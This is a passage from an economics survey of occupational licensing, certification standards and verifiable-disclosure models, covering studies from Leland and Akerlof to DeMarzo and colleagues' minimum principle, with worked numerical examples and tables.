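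This argument depends mostly on the fixed supply of skill. In one of the examples for Leland's model, the price was 1 + 1.5 × (average quality) − (quantity), and a standard of 1/7 helped buyers and sellers equally. In the last row of the table, the standard is the same but no sellers have quality above 0.8.

| Standard | Qualities that trade | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
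| None | 0 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
| 1/7, better sellers can join | 1/7 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.735 |
| 1/7, no better sellers exist | 1/7 to 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.380 | 0.216 | 0.596 |

All the buyers in this example value quality equally, so they pay in full for any improvement and gain only if sellers supply more. When better sellers can't join, the standard reduces supply and buyers lose a third of their gain. Berk and van Binsbergen defend their assumption partly by arguing that training takes years, so the number of skilled people can't respond quickly to a higher price. Their argument is therefore stronger for the first few years after a reform than for the long run.

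The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that charlatans provide nothing but injure no one, and give up no useful work elsewhere, so removing them saves society very little. Keeping out an unqualified surgeon, who can injure patients, would create a real gain, although competition would still determine how much of it reached patients. The second assumption is that buyers estimate the risk correctly. People who overestimate their chance of finding a skilled provider pay too much, and a standard could protect them.

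### Buyers who are content with low quality

Unlike a licence, a certificate lets buyers who are happy with low quality pay less for it. In Shapiro's example, if the certifier kept checking, a certificate for quality of at least 0.5 would also reduce the premium on the best products, because a certified firm would gain no more from cheating than a licensed one.

Berk and van Binsbergen reject certificates as a compromise between licensing and no regulation. Since nobody will knowingly pay for a worthless service, a fully reliable certificate drives out charlatans as effectively as a ban, and competition falls in both cases. In their model, consumers prefer to have neither certificates nor licensing, while skilled professionals prefer licensing. But the sellers in the model are all either skilled or useless, so it leaves out the honest provider of a cheap, plain service, who benefits most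 from being free to trade without a certificate.

### What licensing does to supply and prices

Researchers can measure the loss of supply because American states often treat the same occupation differently. Opticians need a licence in Texas but not in Louisiana. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses a national labour survey that has asked about licences since 2015. It compares occupations that were more heavily licensed in one state than another, after allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. Licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduced employment by 29%.

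Kleiner and Soltas measure the loss of supply directly but infer quality from a model of what buyers spend. They estimate that buyers' greater willingness to pay offset 80% of the price increase. Licensing destroyed about 12% of the value of trade in an occupation. Workers bore 70% of that loss, because higher wages covered only about 60% of what it cost them to qualify. They assume that buyers judge quality correctly and that bad work doesn't hurt bystanders, so their estimate leaves out two common arguments for licensing.

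These figures apply to occupations that only some states license. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing raised willingness to pay by a larger amount in occupations that more states license. If this pattern extends to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, licensing would raise willingness to pay for their services by 50%, which would be enough to make licensing worthwhile.

Patiño Peña (2021), in *The Welfare and Labor Market Effects of Occupational Licensing*, was more favourable to licensing. He included Akerlof's problem of hidden quality in a model fitted to American workers in occupations that mostly don't require a college education. In the model, loosening the rules enough to raise the licensed share of workers by one percentage point lowered consumer welfare by 1.1%, mainly because less able people entered the licensed occupations. This loss depends on the assumption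 that buyers can't tell good workers from bad ones, so it measures the benefit of exclusion in such a market but isn't independent evidence that real markets work this way.

### Whether buyers get better service

The clearest benefit of licensing comes from a market that previously had no rules. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the United States between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to license midwives. They compared places that adopted the laws at different times and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Early in the period, about 700 mothers died per 100,000 live births, so the reduction was roughly 50 deaths per 100,000.

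Anderson and colleagues checked whether the laws had simply coincided with better hygiene by looking at deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, and found no sign that they had. Their estimate is the net effect on mothers, which combines the exclusion of bad midwives, the training of those who remained and any harm from having fewer midwives. The standards varied widely. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required a diploma and an exam.

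Evidence from modern online markets is less encouraging. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large American platform for home improvement. The data covered more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*, a building trade article. Customers cared more about a professional's reviews than about whether the platform had verified a licence. Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or a higher chance that customers would use the platform again. Reviews are an imperfect test of quality, since a customer can judge punctuality more easily than the wiring behind a wall.

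Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, used electronic records of how people drove and passengers' ratings to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers around the border between New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston when the city relaxed its rules. Uber tends to send a nearby driver, so whether a passenger gets a licensed one is largely a matter of chance. Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved service or safety. Drivers who joined in Houston after the change differed markedly in age and experience from those who already had licences, but they drove just as well and received similar ratings.

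A doctoral dissertation on the same two settings illustrates the inconsistency. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, licensed drivers had lower ratings but better safety indicators in New Jersey, and higher ratings but worse safety indicators in Houston. An earlier version of *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, which also covered Seattle, found that licensing reduced the number of drivers and raised base prices.

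Uber checks drivers' criminal and driving records and can remove drivers whose ratings stay low, according to *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Stanford Graduate School of Business). Hall and colleagues therefore estimate what a licence adds to these checks. Midwives were unregulated before the midwifery laws, which may be why the effect of those laws was so much easier to see.

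### Raising the bar for a certificate

A stricter certificate can bring in more sellers, including bad ones. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) studied an eBay policy change that made the badge for good sellers harder to earn, comparing hundreds of product categories. A 2019 version of the study reported that more new sellers arrived after the change, especially in categories where more of the existing sellers had lost their badges. The newcomers included more very good sellers and more very bad ones.

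Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the badge requires 0.5. Average quality is then 0.75 among sellers with the badge and 0.25 among those without it. Raising the requirement to 0.7 raises the averages to 0.85 and 0.35. Buyers will pay more in both groups, so the best and worst sellers have more reason to join the market. Sellers between 0.5 and 0.7 are worse off because they lose the badge and are grouped with much worse sellers.

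Hui and colleagues measured both entry and quality. Some existing sellers improved their service to keep the badge, and Hui and colleagues reported slightly higher overall quality in a 2018 version of their paper. The stricter certificate thus slightly improved quality without the loss of supply that usually comes with a licence, but it didn't exclude the worst sellers.

### How large is the screening effect?

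A licence can raise quality by screening (worse candidates choose not to apply), by failing worse candidates who do apply, or by training everyone who qualifies. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates imply a rough upper limit on the combined effect. If wages rose by 15% and higher willingness to pay offset 80% of that, buyers valued the service about 12% more. Screening accounts for only part of that 12%, and the occupation lost 29% of its workers.

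In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) measured teacher quality by the average admission test score at the college each teacher had attended. Teacher training could hardly change this score, so the measure separated selection from training. They scored 37 kinds of state requirement between 1991 and 2007 and matched them to a survey of 26,280 teachers. When a state's rules became stricter by one standard deviation, the 10th percentile of quality among secondary school teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations, which on a bell curve is about where the 13th percentile used to be.

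Larsen and colleagues also looked for a loss of good teachers. Quality at the 90th percentile fell, but the change was not statistically significant, and neither was the change in average quality. They detected no effect on primary school teachers at any quality level. So the exclusion of weak candidates was real but modest, and any loss of strong ones was too small to detect. However, college selectivity is only a proxy for ability and doesn't measure how well anyone taught.

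Academic course requirements produced most of the effect. Tests for teachers, which are closer to a standard of evidence, had no robust effect on the distribution of quality. Larsen and colleagues also cite Hanushek and Pace, who found that a compulsory exam made college students less likely to become teachers, and Angrist and Guryan, who found that exams did not significantly change teachers' average quality. The people the exams kept away do not seem to have been much worse than those who applied.

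## 1981 to 2017: sceptical receivers, and when commitment adds nothing

A licensing board protects buyers by banning low-quality sellers. When sellers can prove their quality for free, buyers may not need a board, because they can assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call it *unravelling*.

### Why silence comes to mean the worst

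Suppose that quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay what they expect an item to be worth. A seller can prove its quality or stay silent, but cannot lie. If every seller stays silent, the price is 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.5 do better by proving it. Once they do, the remaining silent sellers have an average quality of 0.25, and buyers lower the price for silence to 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 then disclose as well. The price for silence halves each round, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

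Akerlof's used-car market collapses through similar steps, but his sellers leave the market, while these sellers only stop being silent and then sell their goods for what they are worth. Buyers don't need to commit to anything. They pay nothing for a silent seller's goods because they correctly believe that the seller has nothing good to show.

The argument is weaker when the receiver can only accept or reject, because a sender who already expects acceptance gains nothing by proving that it is even better. Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, gives the example of a prosecutor who knows how guilty a defendant is, where every level of guilt from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The prosecutor can make vague statements but not false ones. The judge wants to convict defendants who are at least 70% guilty, and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal.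 If the judge assumes the worst about every vague statement, the prosecutor must prove at least 70% guilt to get a conviction, and the judge makes no mistakes.

In another equilibrium, the prosecutor states that the defendant is "at least 40% guilty" whenever this is true. Half of these defendants are at least 70% guilty, so the judge is just willing to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, although only 30% are guilty enough. The judge could rule out this equilibrium by announcing in advance that only proof of 70% guilt will lead to a conviction. Commitment can therefore help a receiver reach the better of two equilibria, even if that equilibrium can be sustained without commitment.

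People are also less sceptical in practice than the theory requires. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reviews laboratory experiments on disclosure. Senders did not always reveal what they knew, and receivers were too trusting about what senders left out. Disclosure became more common when people played repeatedly and got feedback.

### When some senders have nothing to show

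Silence is a weaker sign of low quality if the sender may have no evidence. In *Communicating with Anecdotes*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing that unravelling then breaks down.

Suppose that a share u of sellers have no evidence, whatever their quality, and no way to prove that they have none. Let x be the *nondisclosure price*, which is what the market pays a seller who shows no evidence. Sellers who have evidence disclose it if their quality is above x and hide it otherwise. The silent group then contains u sellers with an average quality of ½, and (1 − u)x sellers with an average quality of ½x. In equilibrium, the price equals the average quality of the whole group:

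x = [½u + ½(1 − u)x²] / [u + (1 − u)x]

The solution is x = √u / (1 + √u). If a quarter of sellers have no evidence, the nondisclosure price is 1/3, and sellers with evidence that their quality is below 1/3 stay silent. Half of the silent sellers are therefore withholding evidence. Even if only 1% of sellers lack evidence, the price is about 0.09, so the worst 9% of those with evidence can hide among them.

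The sellers without evidence bear the cost. When they make up a quarter of the market, their goods are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 1/3.

### Would a committed buyer pay a different price for silence?

A buyer might hope to do better by announcing in advance the price for sellers who disclose nothing. A lower price would force more sellers to reveal their quality, but it would also increase how much the buyer underpays those who have nothing to reveal.

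Suppose the buyer wants to pay each seller exactly what its goods are worth, and its loss is the square of any error. If a quarter of sellers have no evidence, the best price to commit to is 1/3, the same price the buyer would pay without commitment.

To see why, suppose the buyer raises the nondisclosure price slightly above 1/3. A few more sellers will hide their evidence, but their quality is almost exactly 1/3, so the buyer pays them nearly the right amount whether they disclose or not. The buyer therefore only needs to consider which price best fits the sellers who are already silent, and an uncommitted buyer chooses the price in the same way.

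Hart, Kremer and Perry found in 2017 that commitment also adds nothing in a broad class of disclosure games. In equilibria where the receiver believes any proof it sees, and a sender reveals the truth whenever it loses nothing by doing so, the receiver does as well as if it had committed to the best possible rule.

### When the sender can show only part of the evidence

The earliest results of this kind were about a listener who accepts or rejects a request. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein studied a speaker whose request may or may not be justified, depending on two facts. Only the speaker knows both facts, and the listener can check at most one. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), they let the speaker choose what to show.

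In a small example, the sender is a job candidate who has taken two tests, each scored 1, 2 or 3. The nine possible combinations of scores are the sender's types, and all are equally likely. The employer wants to hire candidates whose scores add up to at least 4, and considers hiring a bad candidate as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one. Candidates can show only one of their two scores.

| Scores | Types out of nine | Good? | Best score to show | Employer who requires a 3 |
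|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | No | 1 | Rejects |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | No | 2 | Rejects |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | Yes | 2 | Rejects |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | Yes | 3 | Hires |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | Yes | 3 | Hires |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Hires |

A naive employer would accept a 2, because two-thirds of candidates who score 2 on a given test are good. That employer would wrongly accept two of the nine types, the ones with a 1 and a 2. An employer who requires a 3 wrongly rejects only one type, the candidate with two 2s.

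No rule can do better. The candidate with two 2s can show a 2 on the first test, but so can a bad candidate who scored 2 and then 1. Showing a 2 on the second test doesn't set them apart either, because a bad candidate who scored 1 and then 2 can do the same. An employer who hires the candidate with two 2s must therefore also hire at least one bad candidate. Glazer and Rubinstein call this counting argument the L-principle and use it to prove that a rule is the best available.

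Now suppose the employer can't commit, and candidates show their best score. An employer who sees a 2 can infer that the other score isn't a 3. Only one of the three types who would show a 2 is good, while everyone who shows a 3 is good, so the employer rejects candidates who show a 2 and hires those who show a 3. This is also the best rule the employer could commit to. The employer turns away one good type, but only because it can't tell that type from the bad ones. By contrast, a receiver who uses a harsh standard to keep bad senders from applying has to reject people it knows to be good.

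With finely graded scores, the same reasoning produces a pass mark. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a speaker wants to show that its average performance in two tasks was better than the population's, but it can reveal its percentile rank in only one of them. If the better rank is m, the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to m, so the claim is true with probability (2m − 1)/m, which reaches one-half at m = 2/3. A listener who requires at least 2/3 is wrong one time in six, compared with one time in four for a listener who accepts anything above 1/2. Once the listener allows for the speaker's choice of which rank to reveal, 2/3 is the ex post cutoff, so the stricter mark isn't a harsh standard.

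The listener's best rule can look arbitrary. Suppose a request is justified if at least three of five facts support it, but the speaker has time to present only two. Each fact is equally likely to support the request or not. A listener who accepts the request whenever the speaker presents two supporting facts is wrong with probability 10/32, because ten of the 32 possible combinations contain exactly two supporting facts.

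The listener can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only two supporting facts from the same group. Anyone with three supporting facts must have two in the same group, so the listener still accepts every justified request. Only four of the ten combinations with exactly two supporting facts have both in one group, so the chance of a mistake falls to 4/32.

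This rule needs no commitment either, as long as everybody knows the groups. A speaker who offers two facts from different groups must have only those two, because anyone with a third would have presented an acceptable pair. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for every best rule in their model, there is an equilibrium in which the listener follows it voluntarily. They also prove that the listener never needs to decide at random. In their 2004 model, however, the listener chooses which fact to check, and choosing at random can help, because a speaker who could predict the check could lie about everything else.

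These results compare commitment with the best equilibrium, but there may be worse equilibria. In the hiring example, candidates who have both a 3 and a lower score might all show the lower one. An employer who expected this would hire everyone, since most candidates showing any given score would be good. No candidate would then have a reason to show a different score, and the employer would be wrong about three types instead of one. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, prove that a committed receiver can be correct up to twice as often as a receiver in the worst equilibrium.

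Hoefer and colleagues also found that the best rule can be very hard to compute. An efficient algorithm can always find some equilibrium. But if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a rule that is right noticeably more than half as often as the best rule.

### Why the two rules coincide

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, identify a condition underlying nearly all of these results. Senders may have several equally good responses to the receiver's best committed rule. If the receiver is equally happy with all of them, the game is *aligned*, and the receiver gains nothing from commitment.

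They prove this by contradiction. Suppose the receiver would always want to switch from the best rule to another once senders had responded to it. The receiver could then have committed to the best rule with a small chance of using the other one instead. They choose the senders' response so that a small enough chance doesn't change it. The receiver would therefore do better with the mixture than with the best rule, which is impossible.

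Glazer and Rubinstein's senders already hold their evidence, want to be accepted whatever their type, and pay nothing to apply. If two responses are equally good for one of these senders, both must give that sender the same chance of acceptance. The receiver cares only about which types it accepts, so it is also indifferent between the two responses.

An application cost breaks this link. When the pass mark is just high enough to deter bad senders, they are indifferent about applying, but the receiver is better off if they don't.

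The other two assumptions matter less when the receiver can only accept or reject. Ben-Porath and colleagues let senders search for evidence without knowing what they will find, and let some types prefer rejection. Commitment still adds nothing if the search is free and doesn't change the sender's quality. But when two candidates compete for one prize, random evidence can make commitment valuable.

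The result needs further conditions when the receiver has more than two options, such as an employer setting a wage. Sher in 2011 and Hart, Kremer and Perry in 2017 covered cases where the receiver is indifferent between any two decisions that the sender likes equally. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman extended the result to several senders in 2019. All three studies assume that senders know exactly what evidence they have.

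Ben-Porath and colleagues use a wage example to show what can go wrong when they don't. Suppose half of all workers are worth 1 and half are worth 2, and the employer wants to pay each worker what they are worth. Each worker supplies one reference, which is a number. References are accurate on average, but a worker can choose between a steady referee and an erratic one. A worker worth 1 could choose a referee who gives a 2 half the time and a 0 otherwise.

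If an employer commits to paying whatever the reference states, a worker has no reason to gamble on an erratic referee, because the average wage would be 1, the same as with a steady one. Workers can then be content with a steady referee, and the employer pays the right wage every time.

Without commitment, the employer won't pay 0 after a reference of 0, because it knows every worker is worth at least 1. A bad reference then costs the worker nothing, so gambling is attractive. If all the workers worth 1 gamble, a third of the references of 2 come from them, and the employer pays only 1.67 after a reference of 2. Commitment helps here because it lets the employer threaten to pay less than it knows the worker is worth.

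### When senders can change what they are worth

Receivers may also need to commit if their standard affects the quality of what senders bring them. In Preusser (2022), *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, the sender always has proof of its quality, but first decides how much risk to take with that quality.

In one of Preusser's applications, a funding agency considers a project from a regional government. Suppose the project costs 0.5 and its value can be anything from 0 to 1. The government can choose any gamble with an average value of 0.4, and riskier gambles cost it slightly more. It wants the money whatever the project is worth.

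An agency that can't commit will fund any project worth more than 0.5. The government therefore chooses a gamble that produces a value of 0.5 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise. The agency funds four projects in five and gains nothing from them.

Now suppose the agency commits to funding only projects worth 1. The government's best gamble succeeds 40% of the time, and the agency gains 0.5 from each success, or 0.2 on average. To achieve this, the agency must be prepared to reject a project worth 0.6, even though it would gain 0.1 by funding it. If the government expected the agency to fund such a project, it would aim for 0.6 or less.

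If the spread of values were fixed, the agency would do best by funding every project worth at least 0.5, and commitment would add nothing. Preusser proves that when the sender chooses the spread, a receiver without commitment typically does no better than it would by ignoring the evidence. The best rule a receiver can commit to always includes a harsh standard.

Higher costs limit how harsh the agency can be, since the government might take no risk at all. Preusser shows that the agency may then have to promise to fund some very poor projects, to compensate the government for taking risks. The best rule accepts high values, rejects middling ones, and sometimes accepts low ones. This result depends on the sender being free to choose any gamble with a given average, and few real applicants are. In a related model by Migrow and Severinov, the sender chooses between improving a project and producing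 evidence about it, and the receiver does best by committing to accept weak evidence.

### Senders who also want to inform

Senders sometimes care about the quality of the receiver's decision as well as getting their way. Haghtalab and colleagues model a sender who has many true anecdotes about the state of the world but can pass on only one. Both parties want the receiver's action to match the state, but the sender would like it shifted somewhat in one direction.

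The sender is tempted to choose an anecdote that exaggerates. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so on average the sender doesn't shift the receiver's action. But extreme anecdotes are less precise than typical ones. Suppose the sender knows the truth and has 100 anecdotes, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the sender always passes on the highest, it will be about 2.5 too high on average. The receiver can subtract 2.5, but a typical error of about 0.43 remains. The anecdote closest to the truth would usually have been within about 0.02 of it.

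Both parties would be better off if the sender could commit to passing on the most representative anecdote. This shows that scepticism can't always undo the damage from selective evidence, since the receiver can correct for a known bias but can't recover the lost precision. It doesn't show that a receiver should announce a standard of evidence, because it is the sender who commits. Haghtalab and colleagues also find that a receiver may even prefer a poorly informed sender who shares its preferences to an expert who doesn't.

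A sender who cares only about acceptance may gain nothing from commitment. In Titova's courtroom, the prosecutor can do as well with verifiable statements alone as by committing in advance to what to reveal. This happens in the equilibrium with the 40% threshold, which is bad for the judge.

### A laboratory test

Burdea and colleagues tested whether receivers without commitment reach the outcome that Glazer and Rubinstein predict. They recruited 540 students at the University of Nottingham to play 30 rounds each, as either a sender or a receiver. In each round, the sender got two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and reported their values to the receiver, truthfully or not. In some sessions a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, and in others if they added up to at least 9. Senders earned 50 pence whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned 50 pence for accepting a good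 hand or rejecting a bad one.

In one version of the game, receivers saw neither card. In the other two, they saw one card, which either the sender or the receiver chose.

When a good hand requires 11, the best rule a receiver can commit to is to accept if one card is at least 7. A sender whose higher card is a 7 has a good hand in seven cases out of 13, so accepting is just worthwhile. If the higher card is a 6, the hand is good in only three cases out of 11. The theory predicts that receivers can do equally well whoever chooses the card.

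| Total needed | Who chose the card | Receivers were right | Best equilibrium | Best reply to actual senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | No card shown | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| 11 | Receiver | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| 11 | Sender | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| 9 | No card shown | 64% | 66% | 72% |
| 9 | Receiver | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| 9 | Sender | 83% | 89% | 89% |

Receivers did much better when they saw a card, and it made no significant difference who chose it. They came close to the best equilibrium without any means of commitment, and the shortfall was statistically significant only when the sender chose the card. Burdea and colleagues didn't test a version in which receivers could announce a binding rule, so the experiment can't show whether commitment would have eliminated the shortfall.

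The two versions produced similar results, but people behaved differently in them. In the sessions that required 11, senders who chose which card to reveal showed the higher one 96% of the time, and receivers judged them mainly by its value. When receivers chose which card to check, they picked the one claimed to be higher only 65% of the time. Their decisions depended more on whether they caught the sender in a lie. They rejected 95% of the senders they caught and accepted most of the others. In both versions, senders with bad hands made a false claim about four times in five, but some admitted that their hand was bad.

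This honesty gave receivers an opportunity that the theory leaves out. When the sender chose the card, receivers could have used a simple rule of accepting only when the sender claimed a good hand and showed at least a 7. This would have earned them more than 99% of what the best possible reply to these senders would have earned.

In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) calculated how often receivers would have been right against the same senders with other pass marks. Receivers who ignored the claims and required a 7 would have been right 81.0% of the time. Requiring an 8 would have lowered this to 79.4%, and accepting a 6 would have lowered it to 75.0%, so a pass mark one step too low would have reduced accuracy nearly four times as much as one a step too high. In practice, receivers tended to be too lenient with a 6, accepting it more than 40% of the time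 when the sender claimed a good hand.

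## 2011 to 2019: sellers who choose their own test, and the case for a higher pass mark

When senders already hold their evidence, a sceptical receiver usually gains nothing from commitment. Many sellers, however, decide what evidence to create. For example, a doctoral student about to look for a job sends a paper to a journal, then tells employers if the journal invites a revision but not if it rejects the paper. An employer who hears nothing can't tell whether the journal rejected the paper, hasn't replied or never received it.

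DeMarzo and colleagues open with this example. In their model, a seller owns an asset and starts out knowing no more about its quality than buyers do. The seller privately picks a test, which produces either a result the seller can prove or a *null result*, which leaves nothing verifiable to show. The seller then discloses the result or stays silent, and competing buyers pay what they expect the asset to be worth. Buyers who see a result also see which test produced it. If the seller stays silent, buyers don't know which test the seller took, and a seller with a bad result can claim to have a null one.

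### The minimum principle

Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that half of all tests give a null result whatever the quality, and that the seller can choose a pass/fail test with any pass mark x. If buyers know the mark, they pay (1 + x)/2 for an asset that passed, which is the average quality above x. Silent sellers are a mixture of null results and failures, so the nondisclosure price is

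π(x) = (1 + x²) / (2(1 + x))

The average price over all sellers is 0.5 at every pass mark, because buyers who know the test are right on average. If buyers could always see which test a seller took, the seller would have no reason to prefer one test to another.

Now suppose that buyers can't see which test a silent seller took, and that they expect a pass mark of 0.618. They pay 0.809 for a pass and 0.427 for silence. A seller who secretly takes an easier test, with a mark of 0.427, passes 28.6% of the time and gets 0.714, the correct price for a pass on that test. The rest of the time the seller stays silent and gets 0.427, which is more than the 0.414 buyers would pay if they knew about the easier test. This raises the seller's average price from 0.5 to 0.509, so sellers won't stick to a mark of 0.618.

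The same reasoning works for any set of tests. Let v be the asset's average value and π* the nondisclosure price in equilibrium. For any test and disclosure rule that a seller might switch to, let π be the average value of the assets whose sellers would stay silent under it. If buyers knew about the switch, they would pay π for silence and the seller would expect v. They don't know, so they still pay π*, and the seller expects

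v + (probability of staying silent) × (π* − π)

A switch is profitable whenever π is below π*, so sellers are in equilibrium if and only if they use the test and disclosure rule with the lowest available nondisclosure price. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the *minimum principle* and describe it as a broad generalisation of unravelling, since buyers again interpret silence in the worst possible way, given what sellers could have done.

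They credit the case of a single test to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), whose *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* studies when firms release news. In its model, investors don't know whether a firm has learned anything, so the firm may wait. Bad news about the market can trigger an immediate announcement, while good news delays the announcement.

With a single test, the seller hides every result worth less than the nondisclosure price. This threshold also makes the nondisclosure price as low as possible. Raising the threshold slightly adds results to the hidden group, which lowers the group's average value if they are worth less than that average and raises it if they are worth more. The average is therefore lowest when it equals the threshold. In the uniform example, the seller's pass mark and the nondisclosure price are both √2 − 1, or 0.414.

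### Why the tests are pass/fail

The nondisclosure price depends only on which results sellers hide. If a detailed test reports exact quality and the seller discloses every result above 0.414, merging those results into a single "pass" doesn't change which results are hidden. So every detailed test has a pass/fail version with the same nondisclosure price and a pass mark equal to that price.

On these results alone, the two versions are equally good for the seller, so any small practical advantage determines which one the seller chooses. Suppose the detailed test gives a null result 51% of the time and the pass/fail version 50%. The nondisclosure prices are then 0.417 and 0.414 respectively, so sellers choose the pass/fail test. For this reason, DeMarzo and colleagues expect simple certificates to dominate wherever sellers choose the evidence and finer results are more expensive or less reliable.

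Sellers will, however, choose the more informative of two tests if it produces a verifiable result whenever the other does, because its nondisclosure price is then never higher. In a related 2018 result, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman found that managers who can hide a project's payoff prefer the riskier of two projects with the same average payoff and the same chance of an early result.

When one test is more accurate and another is more reliable, the seller's choice depends on their nondisclosure prices. DeMarzo and colleagues consider an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The test score equals the asset's value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If this test fails to give a result 2% of the time, the seller hides scores below −0.93 and the nondisclosure price is 0.194. A perfectly accurate test that failed 24% of the time would have about the same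 nondisclosure price, so sellers would be indifferent between the two.

### Why a planner would raise the pass mark

DeMarzo and colleagues then introduce a planner, an imagined regulator who minimises the average squared gap between price and quality. This is the same as maximising the variance of prices, since prices that barely differ between sellers give buyers little information about quality.

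Prices closer to true value don't benefit anybody in the basic model, where buyers compete away any advantage, but they do matter if people act on them. A company that invests more in projects with better test results wastes less money when the results are informative. Informative results also help families judge whether a charter school, which receives a fixed subsidy per pupil, suits them.

At the seller's mark of 0.414, a seller who passes gets 0.707 and one who stays silent gets 0.414. An asset of quality 0.45 therefore sells for 0.707 if it passes, though 0.414 is much closer to its true value. The lower price is closer for every asset below 0.561, the midpoint of the two prices. Failing these assets would make prices more accurate on average even if the two prices stayed the same, and more accurate still once buyers adjust. The adjustment raises the midpoint, which calls for a higher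 mark again. The process ends at a mark of 0.618, halfway between the 0.809 paid for a pass and the 0.427 paid for silence.

The planner's pass mark is always higher than the sellers'. It is the average of the passing and nondisclosure prices, so it is above the nondisclosure price at that mark. Sellers set their own mark at the lowest possible nondisclosure price, which must be lower still or the same. If the planner bans tests with a pass mark below 0.618, sellers choose 0.618, because above 0.414 the nondisclosure price rises as the test gets harder.

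In the example, a better pass mark raises the variance of prices from 0.0178 to 0.0225. The maximum these tests could achieve is 0.0417, if sellers took a fully detailed test and disclosed every result. A detailed test with voluntary disclosure would give 0.0261, so switching to pass/fail testing loses information, and the better pass mark recovers only about half of that loss.

The gain from a minimum standard is much larger when tests are reliable.

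| Tests with a null result | Sellers' pass mark | Variance of prices | Planner's pass mark | Variance of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 0.0178 | 0.618 | 0.0225 |
| 10% | 0.240 | 0.0312 | 0.539 | 0.0515 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.0186 | 0.505 | 0.0613 |

When null results are rare, buyers are suspicious of a seller who reports no result, and they pay that seller little. Sellers then choose tests that almost everyone passes, so buyers learn little from a pass. If sellers still set the pass mark, improving the reliability of tests from 99% to 100% would make them worthless.

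DeMarzo and colleagues note that the seller in their model could also be a non-profit industry body designing a voluntary certificate for its members. Such a body sets its standard too low, whereas Leland's profession sets its standard too high because it profits from the shortage licensing creates.

The case for a higher pass mark extends to tests with several grades, where raising the lowest passing grade by some amount still makes prices more accurate. Regulating the higher grades has an ambiguous effect, because where they should be set depends on the details.

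### Who has to commit

In this model, the planner sets the minimum standard by controlling which tests sellers may take, and lets the market set prices. Buyers commit to nothing. They compete, so each asset sells for its expected value given what they have seen.

Competing buyers can't enforce the standard themselves by refusing to pay extra for easy tests. Suppose they all agreed to treat a pass on any test with a pass mark below 0.618 like silence, and to pay 0.427 for it. Sellers would then choose 0.618, and the agreement would cost buyers nothing because nobody would take an easier test. But if a seller did pass a test with a pass mark of 0.427, the asset would be worth 0.714 on average, and any buyer could profit by breaking the agreement and offering 0.6. A lone receiver is tempted for the same reason to accept good applicants who fall short of a harsh standard.

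DeMarzo and colleagues discuss in a footnote whether the planner should ever distort prices. The planner should not if the test is fixed, because Hart, Kremer and Perry's result on commitment applies. But distorting prices could help if it changes which test sellers take. A rule that gave no credit for passing an easy test would be a useful distortion of this kind.

Other distortions can lead to the same test but do more harm than good. If the planner guaranteed silent sellers a price of 0.618, sellers would again choose a pass mark of 0.618. But the four in five sellers with nothing to show would each receive 0.19 too much. The added pricing error would be about six times as large as the gain in information from the better test.

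### When tests cost money

Sellers as a group gain nothing from testing in this model, but they will still pay for it. In the uniform example, a seller who doesn't test gets 0.414, while one who does expects 0.5. If all sellers face the same cost, they will pay up to 0.086 each, even though they would all be better off if nobody tested. If the cost is above 0.0625, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody tests. Below that, a seller would gain by testing even if buyers expected no tests. If buyers could always see whether a seller had taken a test and which one, no seller would pay anything.

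DeMarzo and colleagues also let the cost of testing differ from seller to seller. Sellers with high costs take no test and stay silent, so buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who failed and are hiding the result. In practice, buyers don't presume that an uncertified firm failed, since certification may have been too expensive or may still be under way.

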